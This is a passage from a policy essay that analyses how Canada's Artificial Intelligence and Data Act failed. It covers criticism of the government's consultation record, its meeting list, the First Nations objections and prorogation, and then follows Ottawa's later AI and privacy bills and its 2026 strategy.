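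The government's case for AIDA rested on preventing such harm. In his November letter, Champagne argued that further delay would leave AI systems unregulated "for many more years" and that harms would be difficult to address after they had occurred. He also warned that uncertainty about the rules would drive away investors. These are good reasons to require testing before release, but they do not explain the lack of a remedy when testing fails. The government could have added a complaints procedure without giving up any of the preventive duties.

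## Public consultation, the end of the bill and CIGI's part in the debate

ISED held no public consultation on AIDA before introducing it in June 2022. It promised instead to consult on the regulations, in two rounds of comment set out in its companion document. Someone commenting on the draft regulations could have argued about how large a gap between men and women a hiring tool should be allowed to produce, but by then Parliament would already have decided that a minister would enforce the law and that a rejected applicant had no right to complain.

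Ana Brandusescu, a doctoral researcher at McGill University, told the business news site The Logic that "there was zero public consultation" before the bill (Hemmadi, 2023, *Digital rights advocates say Ottawa's AI law still needs work*). The closest thing to one was a 2018 consultation on the Digital Charter, which *Missed opportunities in AI regulation* (Brandusescu and Sieber, 2025) describes. It involved 30 round tables and 580 participants, and ISED sorted the results under skills and talent, innovation, and privacy and trust. The consultation took place four years before any federal bill dealt with AI, and AIDA still surprised Canadian AI researchers.

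### The 300 meetings

The minister, Champagne, answered the charge with a number. In September 2023 he told the industry committee that officials had held more than 300 meetings on Bill C-27 since its introduction, and he later gave the committee a list of 314. Andrew Clement, a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto who studies information policy, sorted the list by type of participant. The Hill Times' *AI bill ‘democratically illegitimate’ and litigation ‘likely’ without proper consultations* reported his results:

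| Whom the department met | Meetings |
|---|---|
| Businesses | 216 |
| Government officials | 39 |
| Academics | 28 |
| Civil society groups | 9 |
| Individuals | 6 |
| Entries Clement considered questionable | 15 |

The categories add up to 313, one short of the total. Businesses had about 69% of the meetings and civil society groups about 3%, or 24 business meetings for each civil society meeting. Clement called an entry questionable if he thought the organization had no stake in the bill or the contact was not really a consultation.

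The first meeting on the list took place on 23 June 2022, a week after the minister introduced the bill. The government's evidence therefore supports the critics on the narrow point of timing. Tim McSorley, who coordinates the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group, met an ISED director that August to raise concerns about the bill but did not consider the meeting a legitimate consultation. "Consultation isn't putting out a bill and getting a reaction," he told the newspaper.

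The list covers all of Bill C-27, including the privacy acts, so the number of meetings about AI may have been well below 314. It also shows who had access to officials but not whose advice they took, though the November 2023 amendments give a rough indication. Developers got the clearer division of duties between themselves and their customers that they had asked for, while civil society groups did not get the independent commissioner they had requested. But businesses did not get the narrow list of high-impact uses they wanted either, and the amendments gave them new duties for general-purpose systems. This fits Clement's explanation that ISED had gone for the "low-hanging fruit" of organizations it already dealt with regularly. He did not think the department had acted in bad faith.

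Ryan Turnbull, the minister's parliamentary secretary, defended the process by pointing to the meetings and the "two years' worth of consultations" that would follow on the regulations. His point about the later consultations had some substance, because so much of AIDA depended on regulations. But Scassa had already told Hemmadi in an interview that amendments and regulations would leave the bill's "overall structure and approach" in place. She wanted a national conversation about how to govern AI and saw "no prize" for being the first country to legislate.

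The hearings of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology gave critics a more open forum than the department's meetings. Attard-Frost (2025) reports in *The Death of Canada’s Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* that 137 witnesses appeared and that individuals and organizations submitted 113 briefs. One of the witnesses, the Canadian Labour Congress, told the committee that a proper public debate should have come before the drafting. It also objected that industry and academics dominated the government's AI advisory council, which had no members from unions or civil society.

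### The open letters and the Assembly of First Nations

OpenMedia, a Canadian digital rights group, organized an open letter in September 2023, as the hearings began. Brandusescu and Sieber report that the experts it brought together criticized the bill's oversight and wanted a more independent regulator. A second letter, in December, responded to the minister's amendments, which ran to 38 pages, about as long as the original act, and arrived halfway through the hearings. According to OpenMedia's *Advocates urge full public consultation on controversial AI legislation* (2023), more than 25 organizations and experts warned that the law was now very different and that many witnesses would have no chance to comment on it. They asked the committee to split AIDA from the privacy acts and have it redrafted after a public consultation not run by ISED alone.

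The critics disagreed about what to do if the committee refused to stop the bill. Some groups focused on improving it because many MPs seemed willing to pass it, while Brandusescu and her McGill colleague Renée Sieber wanted the government to drop it and start again. Balsillie, Clement and colleagues (2024), in *AIDA Priority Recommendations Package*, repeated the call for a restart and compared AIDA to an aircraft that was "thoroughly unfit to fly", but also proposed amendments in case the committee went ahead anyway.

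Their first set of amendments would have made consultation a continuing duty. The commissioner would have had to hold public hearings on the effects of AI. A parliamentary committee would have reviewed the act and its regulations within a year of the act taking effect and every three years after that. The minister would have had 90 days to respond to each review with a plan for fixing any deficiencies. This was a practical answer to the problem of delegation because it would have given Parliament a regular chance to examine rules it had never voted on, though not a veto over them.

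On 25 April 2024, 60 organizations, companies, experts and academics asked the minister to withdraw AIDA from Bill C-27 and open it to full public consultation. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association joined the call and described the parliamentary review as "hasty, confusing and rushed" (CCLA, 2024).

The Assembly of First Nations, which represents First Nations across Canada, told the committee in an October 2023 brief that the government had not consulted it before or after introducing the bill. It wrote that the minister "did not hear First Nations" and warned that litigation was likely. It argued that the bill infringed First Nations' rights, including their right to control data about their own people, and that AI could become a new means of racial profiling in banking, health care and criminal justice.

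The other critics mostly wanted good lawmaking practice, whereas the Assembly said the government had an obligation to consult First Nations nation to nation and obtain their consent. A public comment period would not have met that demand. Christelle Tessono, a technology policy researcher, reminded the committee that the government's own action plan on Indigenous rights promised laws "developed in consultation and cooperation with Indigenous peoples". If the minister would not consult, the Assembly wanted at least a clause stating that the act could not reduce First Nations' rights.

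Champagne told The Hill Times that he took these concerns "very seriously" and would reach out to First Nations, but he refused to redraft the bill. He cited witnesses such as Yoshua Bengio, scientific director of Montreal's Mila AI institute, who had told the committee that Canada urgently needed AI legislation and that the bill was moving in the right direction. Bengio also wanted some provisions to apply as soon as the bill passed. Starting over would have delayed any protection the act offered. The government could have avoided this choice by consulting before it introduced the bill.

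### CIGI and its founder

The CIGI authors shared most of their objections with other critics, some of whom had raised them earlier, so it is hard to isolate the institute's influence. However, the scholars Brandusescu and Sieber twice cite a CIGI article by Witzel from August 2022, *A few questions about Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*. They cite it once on the commissioner's dependence on the minister, and once for a lesson from nuclear regulation, that a supervisory body should not also handle the commercial side of an industry. They do not cite Lévesque and Martin-Bariteau's article, which appeared eight months after Witzel's.

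On the commissioner's independence, Lévesque and Martin-Bariteau also cite a brief that Tessono and five co-authors sent to the committee in November 2022. Parliament therefore had this criticism before they published theirs in April 2023.

Lévesque also took part in the debate directly by signing the March 2024 package. It asked for a commissioner who answered to Parliament, for enforcement to move from the minister to that commissioner, and for a way for people to complain. The first two requests match her objections in the CIGI article, and the third would have met part of Artyushina's objection about redress. Lévesque signed as a doctoral researcher at Harvard Law School, so her signature is evidence of her own involvement, not CIGI's.

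Jim Balsillie founded CIGI and chairs its board, but he testified before the committee as the founder of the Centre for Digital Rights, a separate organization that made its own written submission. The Hill Times also identified him by his role at the Centre. On 31 October 2023 he said that AIDA needed to be "scrapped completely". On 14 February 2024, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #111 for Industry, Science and Technology*, he asked for a "complete restart" in which ISED would not draft the law alone. He called for a right for individuals to contest AI decisions that affected them and for a commissioner who would be an independent officer of Parliament.

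At the February hearing, Balsillie called AIDA a "regulatory blank cheque" for ISED. The phrase resembles the CIGI headline, but that is weak evidence that he took it from there. Scassa had used almost the same words in the *Canadian Bar Review*, and Balsillie cited her research in the same part of his statement. He also credited Clement, but did not mention CIGI. "Blank cheque" is also a common expression for unchecked power.

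The government's amendments are also hard to attribute to any one source. They met some of Lévesque and Martin-Bariteau's objections, but businesses and parliamentarians had also pressed for clearer terms. CIGI published several critics, and at least one of their articles entered the academic literature, but there is no good evidence that any of them changed the bill.

### From second reading to prorogation

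Bill C-27 spent more than two and a half years in the House of Commons and never left committee. The House sent it to the industry committee on 24 April 2023, ten months after its introduction, and hearings began five months later. The last scheduled day of testimony was 14 February 2024. The committee set deadlines in March for briefs and amendments, and planned to start its clause-by-clause review after the Easter break. The Liberals did not have a majority on the committee, so they needed another party's support to get the bill through.

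Brandusescu and Sieber take ISED's launch of the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 as a sign that the government still expected the bill to pass. On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign. Prorogation ended the session, and Bill C-27 died along with 25 other bills.

Prorogation was the immediate cause, and it had nothing to do with the merits of AIDA. But it does not explain why the bill was still in committee almost eleven months after the last scheduled testimony. Brandusescu and Sieber attribute the delay to consistent criticism from civil society, business and academia, which they trace to four faults:

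- the government relied on public trust in the data economy without showing that the public would share in the benefits;
- ISED both promoted and regulated AI;
- the public had too little say;
- the bill left out workers' rights, including those of people abroad who label data and moderate content for AI companies.

Attard-Frost, who researches AI governance at the University of Toronto, also blames limited public participation, the bill's unclear scope, and an "imploding government" that did not take responsibility for these errors.

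The criticism probably slowed the bill, since the committee spent weeks trying to get the text of the amendments the minister had offered in response. It is harder to show that the lack of consultation killed AIDA. The privacy acts died too, although according to Brandusescu and Sieber the other parties and industry supported parts of them. A committee normally works through a bill in order, and AIDA came last, so disagreement over the privacy acts could also have delayed AIDA. Earlier consultation might have produced a less contested bill, but it would not have protected it from prorogation.

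Joining AIDA to the privacy acts made matters worse for both. Critics of AIDA repeatedly asked the government to separate them. If it had agreed, the privacy acts could have gone ahead while ISED consulted on AI, though they might still have failed for other reasons.

### What Ottawa did next

The government has since given up on a single law for AI. In *Canada's AI Playbook*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Tony Oweke describes the new approach as building Canadian computing capacity, legislating against specific harms and forming coalitions with other countries. The government released its strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026. Its measures include a certification program for trusted AI and $50 million to expand the AI Safety Institute, according to Promislow, Burns and colleagues (2026) in *Canada’s AI for All Strategy*.

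Critics object that the strategy is largely voluntary and that it puts nobody in charge of coordinating national security across its six parts. In their 2026 CIGI article, Stevenson and da Mota instead prioritized coordinating the rules Canada already has.

Bill C-36, one of two bills that carry out parts of the strategy, is a privacy bill that the government introduced on 15 June 2026. It contains no AI-specific act like AIDA, according to Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation*. It therefore does not revive AIDA's duties for high-impact systems. As of late July, the Parliament of Canada's *C-36, 45th Parliament, 1st session* (2026) listed no activity on the bill beyond its introduction.

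Bill C-36 has revived the dispute over who should enforce the law. According to OpenMedia's campaign page *Fix Bill C-36*, the bill would transfer enforcement of private-sector privacy law from the independent Privacy Commissioner to a new Digital Safety Commission. The cabinet would appoint the commission, which would report to the AI minister, who is also responsible for attracting AI investment to Canada. For critics who had wanted AIDA's commissioner to be as independent as the Privacy Commissioner, this would be a step backward, although the commission would still be more independent of the minister than AIDA's commissioner would have been.

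Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, would create that commission. It would impose a duty of care on large social media platforms and major AI chatbots, and bar children under 16 from holding social media accounts except on services the commission exempted. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told the House heritage committee on 1 December 2026 that the bill left 50 key decisions for later. *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (Geist, 2026) counts 19 for the cabinet to make and 31 for the commission. They include which platforms the bill covers and what those platforms must do to protect children.

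Lévesque and Martin-Bariteau found the same kinds of gaps in AIDA, though here a commission rather than a minister would fill most of them. The government's defence is familiar too. Geist (2026) reported in *Regulator First, Rules Later* that when an MP asked what standards a platform would have to meet for an exemption, the culture minister, Marc Miller, answered that a regulator was needed to "put together precisely these guidelines". Another defender of the bill said in the House that settling every issue in the text would take 1,500 pages, a claim that Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, called implausible.

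Parliament has simpler options than a 1,500-page bill. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, proposed that Bill C-34 state the subjects a platform's safety plan must cover, including addictive design and recommender systems, and leave the details to the commission.

The order of events matters more in Bill C-34 than it did in AIDA, because the age limit could take effect before the commission is ready to grant exemptions. A Conservative MP, citing government estimates, told the House that setting up the regulator and its rules would take 12 to 18 months or more. Laidlaw advised delaying the age limit until the commission could review safety plans. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), the committee had one day of public testimony left on 5 December and would turn to amendments in the new year. This time the government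 has a majority, so it can pass the bill without opposition support.

The government published a discussion paper on AI transparency and took comments until 22 September 2026. In his submission, *An AI Transparency Act for Canada*, Geist (2026) proposed a law that would make AI companies disclose their safety policies, the works they used to train their models, and government demands for user data. He also considered Bill C-36 unlikely to make automated decisions more transparent before 2030. The consultation covered only one part of what AIDA would have regulated, but people could comment before the government had settled on a text, as McSorley had wanted for AIDA.
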